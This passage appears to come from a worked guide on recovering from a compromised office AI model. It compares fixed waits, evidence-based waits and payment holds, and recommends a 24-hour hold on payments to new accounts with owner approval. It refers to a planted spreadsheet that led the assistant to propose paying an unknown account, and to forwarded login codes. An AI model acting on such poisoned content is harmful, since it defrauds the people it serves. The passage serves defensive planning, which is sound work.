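On Monday, *n* was 54 hours. If the bank had held the fraudulent payment for 24 hours without notifying the owner, the money would have left on Tuesday, a day before the owner noticed. The bank also needs to notify the owner of the hold, as providers do during account recovery. If a message to the owner's phone had reduced *n* to two hours, and cancelling had taken ten minutes, a 24-hour hold would have been more than long enough. If the bank had treated silence as refusal, the payment would not have gone out even if the owner had never replied.

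### The waiting period in the office case

| Design | When the assistant returns | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait of seven days | The following Wednesday at 15:00 | A second copy of the weekly job, if someone is watching | False account numbers in files that nobody has checked |
| Wait ended by evidence | When the checks are complete | Whatever the examiner and the tests find | Residue outside the search |
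| Delay on selected actions | The delay starts after the restart | Payments to new or changed accounts | Harmful messages and leaks that the rules don't cover |

The clean-up did not include the spreadsheet that later caused the assistant to propose paying an unknown account, so the spreadsheet would have survived a fixed wait of a week or a month. A wait for evidence would also have missed it unless the checks had covered ordinary files. A hold on payments to new accounts, however, would have stopped the payment even if nobody knew the spreadsheet existed.

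The office owner therefore has little reason to impose a fixed one-week wait. The assistant should stay off until the checks and tests are complete, and at least until 16:00 on Wednesday, when the last mail token expires. If the examination and the cost of downtime count only from 09:00 to 17:00 on working days, the 20 hours in the invented example would run from Wednesday at 16:00 to Monday at noon. The next run of the weekly job may have come due by then, so the owner should check the mail log and the bank account that morning before restarting anything.

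Once the assistant can make payments again, the payment tool should hold the first payment to any new or changed account for 24 hours, notify the owner by phone, and cancel the payment unless the owner approves it. The firm's regular suppliers would be paid as usual, except that a supplier who really had changed banks would receive the first payment a day late.

If the records suggest that an outsider used the forwarded login codes to enter the owner's own accounts, the owner should also require a waiting period after any request to reconnect the assistant. The IT provider would notify the owner and the accountant at the phone numbers it had before Monday, and keep the assistant suspended until it had confirmed the owner's identity in person.
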